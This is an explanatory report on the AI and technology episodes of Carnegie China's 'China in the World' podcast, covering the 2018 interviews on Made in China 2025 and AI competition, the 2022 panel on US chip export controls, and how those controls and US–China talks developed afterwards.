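# China in the World, Paul Haenle's Carnegie podcast: the episodes on AI and technology

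## What is the podcast, and which episodes deal with AI?

Carnegie China's *China in the World* is an interview podcast about Chinese foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, launched it in November 2013 from its Beijing office, the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. Paul Haenle, the head of that office and a former White House official, hosted it until November 2023. Ian Chong, a political scientist in Singapore, hosted it from October 2024 to September 2025. Most of its 215 episodes cover traditional diplomatic topics such as North Korea, Taiwan, the South China Sea, Russia and tariffs.

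AI is a minor subject on the podcast. Haenle published three interviews related to it in the summer of 2018, early in the US–China trade war, and chaired a panel in November 2022, a month after Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Other episodes mention technology only in passing, if at all.

### Haenle and his guests

Haenle trained as a China specialist in the US Army and served twice at the American embassy in Beijing, according to Carnegie China's staff biography, *Paul Haenle*. He became executive assistant to the national security adviser in May 2004. From June 2007 to June 2009 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, mostly under George W. Bush and for a few months under Barack Obama. Until January 2009 he also represented the White House at the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear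 programme, which involved the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. He left the army as a lieutenant colonel in October 2009 and then became the founding director of the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center in Beijing.

Haenle had business interests alongside the Carnegie post. Caixin Global lists him as Asia-Pacific chairman of Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, and as a senior adviser at Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, a consultancy. Stephen Hadley, for whom the consultancy is partly named, was Bush's national security adviser and Haenle's boss. He was also the podcast's first guest, on 5 November 2013, and returned for the hundredth episode in January 2018. Several other guests were Haenle's former colleagues on the National Security Council. So the American guests tend to be people who have made China policy, or hoped to make it again. Jake Sullivan appeared in 2017 and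 2019, before he became Joe Biden's national security adviser, and William Burns appeared in 2018, before he ran the CIA.

In its early days, the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center's *China in the World* advertised conversations with "Chinese and international experts". The Chinese guests are mainly university scholars, and Haenle interviewed five of them in a row for the show's fifth anniversary: Cui Liru, Wang Jisi, Yan Xuetong, Shi Yinhong and Yao Yang. The few episodes on AI and chips also include both Chinese and international experts, with two of the six guests having taught at mainland Chinese universities.

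Early episodes were short, and Carnegie often cut one conversation into two parts. From May 2020 Haenle also recorded live discussions, usually with two or three guests for about an hour, and in 2023 he held a couple of them on Twitter. That year Carnegie also made anniversary episodes from old clips. During Haenle's ten years as host, Tong Zhao, a Carnegie specialist on nuclear weapons, and Wang Tao, a Carnegie scholar of energy and climate, each ran a number of interviews. In a few joint episodes with other podcasts, Haenle answered the questions.

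### The change of host

Haenle's last episode came out on 13 November 2023, just before Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco. His guest was Ian Chong, also known as Chong Ja Ian, an associate professor at the National University of Singapore and a nonresident scholar at Carnegie China, as the centre is now called. Carnegie China brought the show back eleven months later, on 28 October 2024, with Chong as host. Of his ten episodes, eight are about Southeast Asia or countries in it, and the other two are about Japan and South Korea. None is about AI, though one from December 2024 deals with online disinformation.

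The tenth, on Indonesia, came out on 1 September 2025. In June 2026 it was still the newest item in Carnegie China's feed, and the show's web page now carries only a short description. It is unclear whether the podcast has ended. It is still the only podcast that Carnegie China lists. On 3 December 2025, the centre announced that Damien Ma was becoming its director, a post Haenle once held (Carnegie China, 2025).

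Carnegie still covers AI elsewhere. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a November 2025 episode of another Carnegie podcast, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) asked what beating China in AI would even mean.

### Three terms

Some policy vocabulary runs through the relevant episodes, and Haenle's guests use it without much explanation.

*Strategic competition* is the view, dominant in US policy since about 2017, that China is a long-term rival in technology, trade and security. One of the 2018 interviews has the term in its title.

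*Export controls* are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The relevant controls here date from October 2022 and cover advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

*Decoupling* means deliberately separating the US and Chinese economies, or only their technology sectors. A rival podcast, HD's *The U.S.-China Conversation*, uses the word in the narrower sense, for a technology world dividing into two spheres. On Haenle's show the word usually has the broader sense, so a guest who calls decoupling impractical may be thinking of soybeans and car factories as much as chips.

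### The core episodes

An episode belongs to the core if a published summary of it mentions artificial intelligence or semiconductors. Four pass.

| Title | Date | Length | Guests | Why it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo on Made in China 2025 | 28 June 2018 | 17 min | Paul Triolo, Eurasia Group | China's plan to upgrade its industry; US limits on Chinese investment in AI |
| U.S.-China Tensions over Trade and Technology | 19 July 2018 | 26 min | Chen Dingding, Jinan University | AI as a strategic technology in the trade dispute |
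| Technology and Innovation in an Era of U.S.-China Strategic Competition | 9 August 2018 | 23 min | Elsa Kania, Center for a New American Security | Competition in AI and its military side |
| U.S.-China Relations After the Midterms | 15 November 2022 | 60 min | Chong Ja Ian, Carnegie China; Yun Sun, Stimson Center; Da Wei, Tsinghua University | The chip export controls, among other subjects |

The three 2018 interviews are consecutive entries in the catalogue, exactly three weeks apart. They look like a short series, though Carnegie did not bill them as one. The timing fits the news, as the Trump administration had announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods that March. One of its main grievances was Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing and rely less on foreign technology. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear again in Carnegie's summaries after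 August 2018.

The four episodes make up just under 2 per cent of the podcast's 215. Their share of the running time is about the same, at a little over two hours of the roughly 120 that Carnegie China has published. That overstates the coverage of AI, because the panel takes up nearly half of those two hours and also covered the midterm elections, Taiwan and the Chinese Communist Party's congress. By comparison, about twenty episodes have North Korea or its leader in the title. In June 2015 Haenle and Wang Tao spent a quarter of an hour on petroleum coke, a dirty by-product of oil refining. No summary mentions AI governance or AI safety.

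The number of episodes that deal with AI depends on which summaries one uses. Carnegie's own summaries mention artificial intelligence for two episodes, Chen's and Kania's. The online magazine ChinaFile reposted Triolo's interview with a fuller write-up, *Made in China 2025*, which also mentions AI and brings the count to three. No summary from 2013 or 2014 mentions AI. The closest is from November 2013, when Wang Yizhou of Peking University discussed cyberspace as one possible area of US–China cooperation. Three episodes from 2016 have no summary, but two are about US–China relations in general and the third is about a South China Sea ruling.

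This test will miss some conversations about AI, since guests on an hour-long panel about US–China relations in 2023 could easily have spent ten minutes on chips without anyone at Carnegie writing it down. Carnegie advertised four conversations as dealing with AI, but the number that touched on it is probably higher.

### What survives of them

All four episodes are available as audio, but the three interviews have only written summaries, since neither Carnegie's feed nor ChinaFile carries a transcript. Carnegie's two-sentence summaries give the topic and the guest's job but no argument. This report therefore takes the arguments of Triolo, Chen and Kania from ChinaFile's summaries, which each add four or five sentences reporting the guest's opinions. ChinaFile's summary of the Chen interview is titled *U.S.-China Tensions over Trade and Technology*. *Technology and Innovation in an Era of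 U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2018), the listing of Kania's interview by her own institute, CNAS, repeats Carnegie's short text.

The summaries condense twenty minutes of talk into five sentences. An editor chose which points to keep and how to phrase them, and a speaker's qualifications are usually the first thing cut. The summaries are therefore good evidence that a guest took a position, but poor evidence of how firmly the guest held it and no evidence of what the guest left out.

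The 2022 panel has the best record of the four, because Carnegie posted a video as well as the audio, but the least useful summary. In it, Carnegie describes the state of US–China relations and asks about Biden's China policy and Beijing's response, but reports no answers. The line about many people in China feeling that Washington wants to slow their country's rise is Carnegie's own background, not a view attributed to Da Wei or anyone else on the panel.

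Dates and episode numbers also vary between listings. Carnegie dates Kania's interview to 9 August 2018, her institute to 13 August and ChinaFile to 28 August. The episode that Carnegie celebrated as its hundredth is number 99 in the feed. Carnegie's dates are preferable.

### Episodes that only touch on the subject

Another fifteen episodes have some connection to technology, decoupling or official talks that might later include AI. The list includes marginal cases. Burns is on it only because, according to ChinaFile's *China in the World Podcast*, he cites "revolutions in new technologies" among the forces changing the world.

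| Title | Date | Length | Guests | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Norms in US-China Relations | 15 September 2017 | 15 min | Tim Maurer | The 2015 agreement on cyber theft, and talks on norms |
| Ambassador William J. Burns on a World in Transition | 6 June 2018 | 22 min | William Burns | New technologies, in passing |
| How Can China Address Global Concerns over its Trade and Economic Policies | 12 October 2018 | 39 min | Da Wei | Forced technology transfer, industrial policy |
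| The U.S.-China Economic Relationship: Engagement and Decoupling | 30 January 2019 | 26 min | Yao Yang | Decoupling |
| How Might a Democratic President Deal with China? | 25 June 2019 | 29 min | Jake Sullivan | Technological competition as background |
| Was Engagement with China Really Such a Failure? | 17 December 2019 | 20 min | Andy Rothman | Decoupling |
| Pulling U.S.-China Relations Back from the Brink | 29 September 2020 | 45 min | Zha Daojiong | Better channels for official talks |
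| U.S.-China Relations Under Biden – A Look Ahead | 3 December 2020 | 61 min | Evan Feigenbaum, Xie Tao | Confrontation over emerging technologies |
| Can China and India Get Back on Track? | 22 November 2021 | 60 min | Han Hua, Darshana Baruah | India's limits on Chinese apps and technology investment |
| U.S.-China Relations One Year Into the Biden Presidency | 28 March 2022 | 94 min | William Choong, Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Tong Zhao | Trade and technology tensions |
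| 10 Years of U.S.-China Diplomacy | 8 February 2023 | 42 min | Clips from more than 20 interviews | What high-level meetings achieve |
| What Comes Next for U.S.-China Relations? | 9 August 2023 | 64 min | Evan Medeiros, Dennis Wilder, Amanda Hsiao, Chong Ja Ian | The restart of high-level talks |
| 10 Years of US-China Trade Relations | 31 October 2023 | 36 min | Clips from earlier interviews | New working groups on trade and finance |
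| Xi and Biden Meet at APEC | 13 November 2023 | 25 min | Ian Chong | The coming leaders' meeting |
| Southeast Asia and Disinformation | 12 December 2024 | 44 min | Sutawan Chanprasert, Ibrahim Suffian | Online disinformation campaigns |

Carnegie's summaries of these episodes vary in detail. The summary of the Rothman interview sets out his case against decoupling at some length, but the one for Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, gives only his name and position and none of his arguments, even though the interview's title mentions decoupling.

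## What did the guests of 2018 and 2019 say about competition in AI?

Two Chinese government plans form the background to the interviews of summer 2018. One of them, Made in China 2025, aims to make China the world's leading manufacturer, with an emphasis on high-tech industries, according to US-China Today's *Q&A with Professor Yu Zhou on Made in China 2025* (2019). Bloomberg (2018) named semiconductors, medical equipment, clean energy and wide-body aircraft among the plan's targets.

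The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan specifically for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the plan aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Elsa Kania, the guest of the August 2018 interview, had described the plan ten weeks earlier in a research brief, *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018). The plan projects an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, and at least fifteen government bodies have work to do under it. Cities and provinces added their own plans. Beijing planned a 13.8 billion yuan park for up to 400 AI companies, and the province of Zhejiang wanted to recruit 1,000 specialists. Four big companies each took charge of a field: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba's cloud business in smart cities, Tencent in medical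 imaging and iFlytek in speech.

The trade war was only a few months old. By September 2018 Trump's tariffs covered nearly half of China's exports to the United States, according to Carnegie China. One American complaint was that China unfairly extracted intellectual property from multinationals entering its market. The Treasury also appeared to be planning restrictions on Chinese investment in what the White House called "industrially significant technology", a proposal to which Triolo's advice is directly relevant. ChinaFile linked to a debate about the plans beside its write-up of the Triolo interview.

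### Was Chinese industrial policy a threat?

Paul Triolo, who covered technology for the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told Haenle that Beijing wanted a more competitive manufacturing base and self-sufficiency in key high-tech industries. According to ChinaFile's summary, he noted concerns that Beijing's policies broke its obligations to the World Trade Organization and encouraged the unfair acquisition of Western technology to dominate key sectors. The policies also risked creating more factories than demand could support and distorting global markets.

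The wording doesn't show how far Triolo shared the concerns about trade rules and technology. He did advise American policymakers not to restrict Chinese investment in fields like AI, because that would suppress innovation where the two countries already collaborated extensively. He also advised them not to overreact to Made in China 2025, since it was unclear how well the policy would work.

The point about collaboration is the stronger of his two reasons for restraint, because it does not depend on a forecast. The other, uncertainty about whether the policy would succeed, could as easily have led a nervous official to act early. Overcapacity also does damage even when an industrial policy fails, since subsidised factories that never lead the world can still push down prices for everyone else.

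Three weeks later Chen Dingding, a professor of international relations at Jinan University, gave Haenle a Chinese view of the dispute. He blamed the worsening relationship on Trump's trade policies and on a growing American consensus that policy toward China needed rethinking. That consensus has outlasted Trump's first term. Joe Biden kept the tariffs after taking office in January 2021, which suggests the rethinking went well beyond Trump.

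Chen said Beijing and Washington disagree in principle about industrial policy, which Beijing regards as a legitimate tool for economic growth, while Washington thinks market forces should take the lead. ChinaFile attributes the first view to the Chinese government and does not record Chen defending it. He and Haenle agreed that there should be a clear line between market and state, and that without one, policies such as Made in China 2025 would keep causing trouble.

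The surviving record of Chen's opinion on AI is very general. He thought that technology was moving too fast for anyone to predict its full effect on world affairs. He expected it to be very important in relations between the great powers and wanted governments to study its implications for foreign policy. The summary contains no claim from him about which country was ahead or about military uses.

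Several of Haenle's other Chinese guests that autumn also criticised Beijing's economic policy, judging by Carnegie China's summaries. In October Da Wei, then at the University of International Relations in Beijing, said that policymakers and academics were beginning to reflect on the need for further reform, but that vested interests made reform hard. He agreed with Haenle that China should acknowledge other countries' concerns, which Haenle said included forced technology transfer and industrial policy. In December Shi Yinhong of Renmin University thought China should treat private and state-owned companies equally and address the core demands in Washington's formal trade complaint.

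Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University credited China's growth to market reforms and the private sector, but he attributed the tension with Washington mainly to the narrowing gap in national strength. If Yan was right, a clearer line between market and state would remove a grievance but would not end the rivalry.

In these summaries, no guest defends Made in China 2025 outright. The Chinese scholars mostly discussed it as a cause of friction and a matter for domestic reform, while Triolo saw it as an economic challenge of uncertain size. Kania, who was writing largely about the Chinese army at the time, gave the sharpest warning of the three summer guests.

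### The Go match

Kania was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She had written a long report there on how China might use AI in war (Kania 2017). In the interview, according to ChinaFile, she said a computer's victory over a human at Go in 2016 had spurred China's government and military to develop AI rapidly.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go. The program used neural networks called value networks to judge positions and others called policy networks to choose moves. DeepMind trained them first on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo found tactics that human players had not anticipated. In May 2017 it also beat the world champion, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Chinese censors banned websites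 from streaming that match live, and Kania thought this might be because Google was a sensitive subject.

Chinese officers were interested because Go is a game of complex strategy, which they likened to command in war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, usually learns from other countries' wars, but its thinking on AI was prompted "not by a war but by a game", as Kania wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017). The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and its strategists concluded that a machine might analyse a battle at least as well as a human commander.

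Some went further and expected a battlefield "singularity", when fighting moves too fast for people to follow. An army that still required a person to approve each decision would then be at a disadvantage. Kania attributed this idea only to "certain PLA thinkers", and she thought it was too early to say how China's approach to human control of weapons would differ from America's. She thought the two countries should hold talks on the question.

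Kania's written claim about the AlphaGo match is more careful than the one-line version in the podcast summary. In *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, she wrote that the decision to draw up the national AI plan "appears to have been catalyzed in part" by AlphaGo's win, and that one might call the win a "Sputnik moment" for China, a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending more on science. She also cited the AI strategies that the Obama administration published in 2016 as an influence.

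There is good evidence that the match affected the Chinese army. In April 2016, within weeks of Lee's defeat, a Chinese military journal published a summary of a workshop on the match and its lessons for command. The participants came from the PLA's leading academies. A commentary by the army's Joint Staff Department later cited AlphaGo as proof of AI's potential in command and war-gaming, according to the Hoover Institution essay.

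The link to the civilian plan is less direct. The plan came out sixteen months after the match, and the example in Kania's footnote at that point in her text is the same military workshop. China's government had also funded AI research since the late 1980s, and Kania herself wrote that the rapid advances of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent predated the recent plans. The match probably sped up a policy that China would have adopted anyway.

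### Entanglement and espionage

Kania's main argument in the interview was that American and Chinese innovation are deeply entangled, and that any policy has to start from that entanglement. She argued this at greater length in *Technological entanglement*, a 2018 brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The two countries' companies and researchers also work together, she wrote, even though people talk about an AI race or even an arms race. AI research is open and often collaborative, even between competitors, she added, and both sides can gain.

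The Chinese state can draw on private companies and universities for military purposes, in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Xi Jinping's government has a national strategy, "military-civil fusion", to break down the barriers between civilian and defence research. Kania called the result a "dual-use dilemma", in which the openness that makes science work in a democracy can also help a rival's army or surveillance system.

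iFlytek is a good example. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a partnership with the company in 2018, as the Hoover Institution essay notes. This was the same iFlytek that had charge of speech technology under China's national AI effort. Baidu, too, led a national laboratory for deep learning and set up a joint laboratory on military command with an institute of a state-owned defence group. None of this shows that the MIT partnership helped the PLA. It does show why an American university might struggle to know whether it had.

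*Tech entanglement* (2018), CNAS's listing of an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts part of the responsibility on American companies. According to the listing, companies that were unaware of Beijing's priorities or indifferent to them risked being exploited by the Communist Party or becoming complicit in its surveillance.

In the interview Kania said that China was exploiting American openness through human and cyber espionage. The accusation was serious because the two governments had agreed in 2015 not to support cyber theft of intellectual property. ChinaFile's summary gives no cases. Kania recommended targeted measures against China's unlawful acts. She also said that foreign investment and collaboration were integral to American innovation, and that it would be hard to protect technology while benefiting from cooperation with China.

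Targeted measures are harder to design than the phrase suggests, because much of what worried Kania was legal. Her brief for ASPI refers to "licit and illicit means", and *New Frontiers* lists licit ones including investments, acquisitions, joint ventures, research centres abroad and the recruitment of talent to work in China. A policy aimed only at spying and theft would leave these untouched, while a broader one would start to restrict the cooperation she wanted to keep. The summary does not record where she would have drawn the line, or any specific measure.

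Triolo and Kania agreed on the facts of collaboration and both saw value in Chinese investment, but they differed over how much protection was needed. Triolo's recorded advice on AI is to avoid restricting investment. Kania wanted to act against espionage, and the dual-use dilemma she describes in her writing is a reason to scrutinize some lawful partnerships too.

But she did not think that China owed its progress to theft. *New Frontiers* describes Chinese researchers as increasingly at the forefront in biotechnology, AI and quantum technology. The Strategy Bridge's April 2018 essay *Rivalry in Rejuvenation?* similarly describes China's advances in innovation as real, and adds that technology transfer, including extensive theft, has helped in certain sectors.

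### The 2019 episodes on decoupling

If entanglement is a security problem, one possible answer is decoupling, or separating the two systems. Two guests, both economic specialists, discussed it in 2019, but neither episode's description mentions AI.

The published description of Yao Yang's January interview includes none of his arguments, but he opposed decoupling in a separate speech, which ChinaTalk translated in *PKU Dean on The Malice Behind Calls To Cut US-China Ties*. He said that self-reliance did not really benefit China, that China's interests overlapped substantially with the West's, and that the trade war mattered little to the Chinese economy. He may have told Haenle the same.

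Andy Rothman, the December 2019 guest, was an adviser at the investment firm Matthews Asia and had worked on economic policy at the American embassy in Beijing. Carnegie China's *Was Engagement with China Really Such a Failure* summarises his case. He argued that engagement had achieved many of its goals: China had liberalised its economy dramatically, bought a great deal from American companies and supplied American consumers with cheap goods. He considered decoupling impractical because the economies were so integrated and American companies relied so heavily on the Chinese market, and politically unfeasible because American allies would be reluctant to support it.

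Rothman wanted Washington to pursue limited goals, such as better market access and protection of intellectual property, and to give up on overhauling China's economy. The first step was to secure the "Phase One" trade deal, which the two countries signed the following month and which required China to import an additional $200 billion of American goods over two years. At the end of 2021 American officials said that China had failed to meet its commitments, according to Carnegie China, and by October 2023 talks on subsidies and investment restrictions had stalled. The limited approach had poor results, though the more ambitious one did no better.

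### How the arguments look now

In 2017 Kania wrote that China was able to keep pace with the United States in AI, or perhaps even overtake it. American models still lead. Introducing a discussion with its fellow Daniel Remler in November 2026, CNAS noted that the United States was still seen as ahead at the frontiers of AI. But in the discussion's title, CNAS asked whether China was winning "the AI race that matters", so having the best model may not settle who is winning.

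China does better in published research. The University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* reports that China leads in 66 of the tracker's 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight. The tracker counts the most cited 10 per cent of research papers. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) warns that this measures research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology. Still, China's ambitions have not come to nothing, despite Triolo's uncertainty in 2018. A count of papers cannot show how much Made in China 2025 contributed to this.

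The entanglement that Kania described has loosened. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* uses ASPI's data on more than 7 million papers and finds that research collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and are now involved in slightly more than one in four, although the United States remains China's largest research partner.

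Raw numbers of joint papers can mislead here, because the volume of research has grown so much: the data contain five times as many publications for 2024 as for 2005. ASPI therefore calculates a "collaboration intensity". It divides the two countries' joint research by the geometric average of their total outputs, which is the square root of one total multiplied by the other:

intensity = joint research ÷ √(US output × Chinese output)

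If both countries double their output and their joint work doubles too, the intensity stays the same. A paper with one American and one Chinese author also counts for more than a paper that has several German authors as well as those two. By this measure, collaboration is gradually returning to its 2005 level.

The fall began around the time Washington introduced policies on the security risks of research, and the article treats it as a sign that they are working. Another possible cause, which the article does not consider, is the pandemic, which closed borders from early 2020. The figures also cover 74 technologies, not only AI. Kania's idea of entanglement also included things that joint papers don't measure, such as investment and Chinese researchers working in American laboratories. Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training* reports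 that in 2018 Kania still saw the United States as the main centre for top AI talent.

Rothman expected America's allies to resist decoupling, but several have gone along with it in research. The Australian Research Council cut its funding for projects with collaborators based in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024, and funding for joint projects from Britain's main research funder fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Italy, by contrast, has steadily deepened its scientific cooperation with China. Rothman was talking about whole economies, though, and a government loses far less by dropping a research grant than by giving up a trading partner.

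The Justice Department's China Initiative came closest to testing Kania's idea of targeted measures. It was meant to investigate and prosecute economic espionage and intellectual property theft linked to China, much as she had recommended. In practice, The Strategist reports, prosecutors concentrated on academics who had not properly disclosed their ties to Chinese institutions when applying for federal research grants. Undisclosed ties can matter, but they are very different from spying, and these prosecutions probably discouraged some of the ordinary collaboration that Kania wanted to keep. Congress is now pushing to revive the programme.

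## What did the episodes say about chip export controls and US–China talks?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. The rules limit China's ability to build and maintain supercomputers and to manufacture advanced semiconductors at home, according to WITA, a trade-policy forum in Washington. They also bar American people and companies from supporting the production of these chips in China, even indirectly, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022). The controls went well beyond the targeted measures against espionage that Kania had recommended to Haenle in 2018.

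Chips matter for AI because training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, again and again as it processes its training data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in practice, would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them would need seventeen days, and a company that could get only a thousand would wait almost six months. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so the links between them matter as well as their own speed, and the 2022 rules set thresholds for both.

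### The panel after the midterms

Haenle's panel met online on 9 November 2022, a month after the chip export controls came out and a day after the US midterm elections. According to Carnegie's description, the controls had raised the stakes of US–China competition, and many people in China now felt that Washington was trying to slow their country's rise.

Carnegie wrote that description before the discussion took place. The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie China Global Dialogue* (2022), an advance notice, contains the same text and says Haenle "will moderate" the discussion. The description shows what Haenle planned to raise, but no transcript has turned up, and the written record attributes no argument about chips to Chong Ja Ian, Yun Sun or Da Wei.

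On an earlier visit to the show, in September 2019, Da Wei told Haenle that most Chinese people believed the United States sought to undermine China's rise, according to Carnegie China. The suspicion Carnegie described in 2022 therefore predated the chip controls by at least three years. Da Wei also said that Trump's tariffs had made it harder for Beijing to offer concessions, even ones in its own interest, without looking weak. Chip controls could have the same effect, though he is not recorded as saying so.

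The Commerce Department said the export controls were meant to keep sensitive technology with military uses from China's armed forces and its intelligence and security services. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that they were meant to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's ability to develop chips, and called them the most expansive export controls in decades. Both accounts can be true. If Chinese civilian companies share technology with the army, as Washington feared, then keeping chips from the army means keeping them from the companies too. For a Chinese engineer working on translation software, the effect would be much the same as that of an attempt to hold the country back.

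Three days after the panel, Haenle and Sher (2022) called for Biden and Xi, who were about to meet at the G20 summit, to re-establish effective lines of communication. They listed technological competition, alongside Ukraine and Taiwan, among the causes of strained relations, and did not expect one conversation to settle much.

### Jake Sullivan, before and after

Jake Sullivan, twice Haenle's guest while out of government, was Biden's national security adviser when the controls came out.

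According to ChinaFile, Sullivan argued in the first interview, from December 2017, that American strategy failed to connect foreign policy with economic policy, while China and other significant countries already treated economic power as a core part of statecraft. He thought Washington should study how to make better use of its economic tools and influence for national security. He also considered the vitality of the American middle class a central challenge. He credited Trump with bringing the issue into foreign policy but criticised many of his remedies, and he wanted the United States to keep its alliances and continue promoting democracy and human rights.

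There is no evidence that Sullivan called for chip controls on the show. The summary of the first interview does not mention chips or single out export controls from other economic tools used for security, such as sanctions, trade agreements and loans to friendly governments. For the second interview, in June 2019, Carnegie China's text gives only the topics, which were how a Democratic president's China policy might differ and what part China would play in the 2020 campaign. It mentions growing technological competition, but as background to a meeting between Trump and Xi.

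Sullivan argued for the chip export controls while in office. In September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out, he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The Wire China, a business magazine, calls this the Sullivan doctrine and pairs it with his slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a small number of critical technologies.

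In the 2017 interview, he had wanted economic power used for security, and the controls did that. He had also argued for preserving alliances, but Washington issued the controls alone. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, announced their own restrictions only in 2023. By his standard, acting before the allies was risky, even though they eventually followed.

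Haenle returned to Sullivan's policy in May 2023 with William Kirby, a historian of China at Harvard. They talked mainly about universities but, according to Carnegie China, also discussed recent speeches by Sullivan and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen on economic policy toward China. Sullivan had defended the chip controls in his speech, so the controls may well have come up, though the published summary does not mention them.

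### What became of the controls

The first rules restricted only chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia kept its chips fast but slowed the links to get under the second threshold, and sold the result in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the threshold for links, so the rules covered those chips too. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle.

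Trump's second administration tightened the rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. That summer it allowed sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

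The H200 was about a generation behind Nvidia's best, so this looks rather like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. But in April 2026 both chambers of Congress introduced some of the strictest chip export measures yet aimed at China, according to an opinion article in China-US Focus.

The controls have probably slowed China but have not stopped it. The best Chinese open models trail the leading American ones by months. It is harder to say how much of that gap is due to the controls. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would have started behind Nvidia even without them. The controls made its work harder by cutting off equipment, but they also gave it customers who might otherwise have bought American chips. Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency in high technology did not come from the controls, since it dates to at least 2015.

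### The cyber agreement as a precedent

The episode that came closest to discussing a bilateral rule for technology was in September 2017, when Haenle spoke for a quarter of an hour with Tim Maurer, co-director of Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative. They began with the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against cyber theft for commercial advantage. According to ORF, an Indian think tank, the two governments had also agreed to help with each other's cyber crime investigations and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline.

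According to ChinaFile, Maurer considered the 2015 hacking of the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the US government's staff records, a key development because it alerted Washington to what cyber attacks could do. The agreement would not have forbidden that attack, because it banned only theft that benefits companies. Stealing another government's personnel files is ordinary espionage, which both sides kept the right to conduct.

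Maurer thought that bilateral deals like this one could make broader ones easier to reach, and later events gave him some support. China soon reached a similar agreement with Britain. Carnegie Endowment (2021) later argued that Obama was far more likely to succeed by dealing with Xi directly than by starting in the G20, and that the American and Chinese commitment then made it much easier for other countries to adopt the norm.

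He also said that as such norms became more common, governments would need effective ways to track and enforce them. Tracking and enforcement were the weak point of the 2015 agreement. HCSS's *Responding to Chinese Economic Espionage* (2021) says Chinese cyber espionage fell significantly after the agreement, then resurged as relations soured. The United States accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement seems to have worked while both governments wanted a good relationship, but it had little power to bind them after that.

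ChinaFile's summary of the interview does not mention AI, but the problem Maurer raised is likely to be worse with AI. The victim of a cyber theft can sometimes find the intrusion and trace it, whereas a government has far less evidence of how a rival trained a model or what the rival's army allows the model to decide.

### Reopening talks in 2023

By early 2023 Washington and Beijing had trouble holding even routine meetings. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to China that February after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. He went in June, and Yellen and the climate envoy John Kerry followed in July.

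Haenle discussed the visits with four guests on Twitter on 19 July. The episode Carnegie released on 9 August is almost certainly the same conversation, since it has the same guests and format. Carnegie published an edited portion of the July discussion, which provides a rare record of a guest's argument in something close to the guest's own words.

In *Negotiating U.S.-China Competition* (Haenle, Medeiros and colleagues, 2023), Evan Medeiros, who had advised Obama on Asia, called the moment a "period of reconnection". The visits had stopped the decline of the previous six months, but competition remained the core of the relationship. He thought the two governments were now negotiating the terms of that competition, each trying to learn what mattered most to the other and where the limits were. He expected this to last for quite a while, unless another shock like the balloon disrupted it.

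Chong agreed with much of this and described relief in Southeast Asia. He said renewed contact might put a floor under the rivalry, though "not a hard floor", and that nobody had offered a concrete proposal for cooperation. Smaller countries still worried about getting caught between the two powers.

Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University thought Yellen's trip was useful because she met newly promoted Chinese officials whom Americans hardly knew. He was less happy that only American officials were travelling, and thought relations would not stabilise until senior Chinese officials visited the United States too. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then visited Washington in October, and Xi travelled to San Francisco in November.

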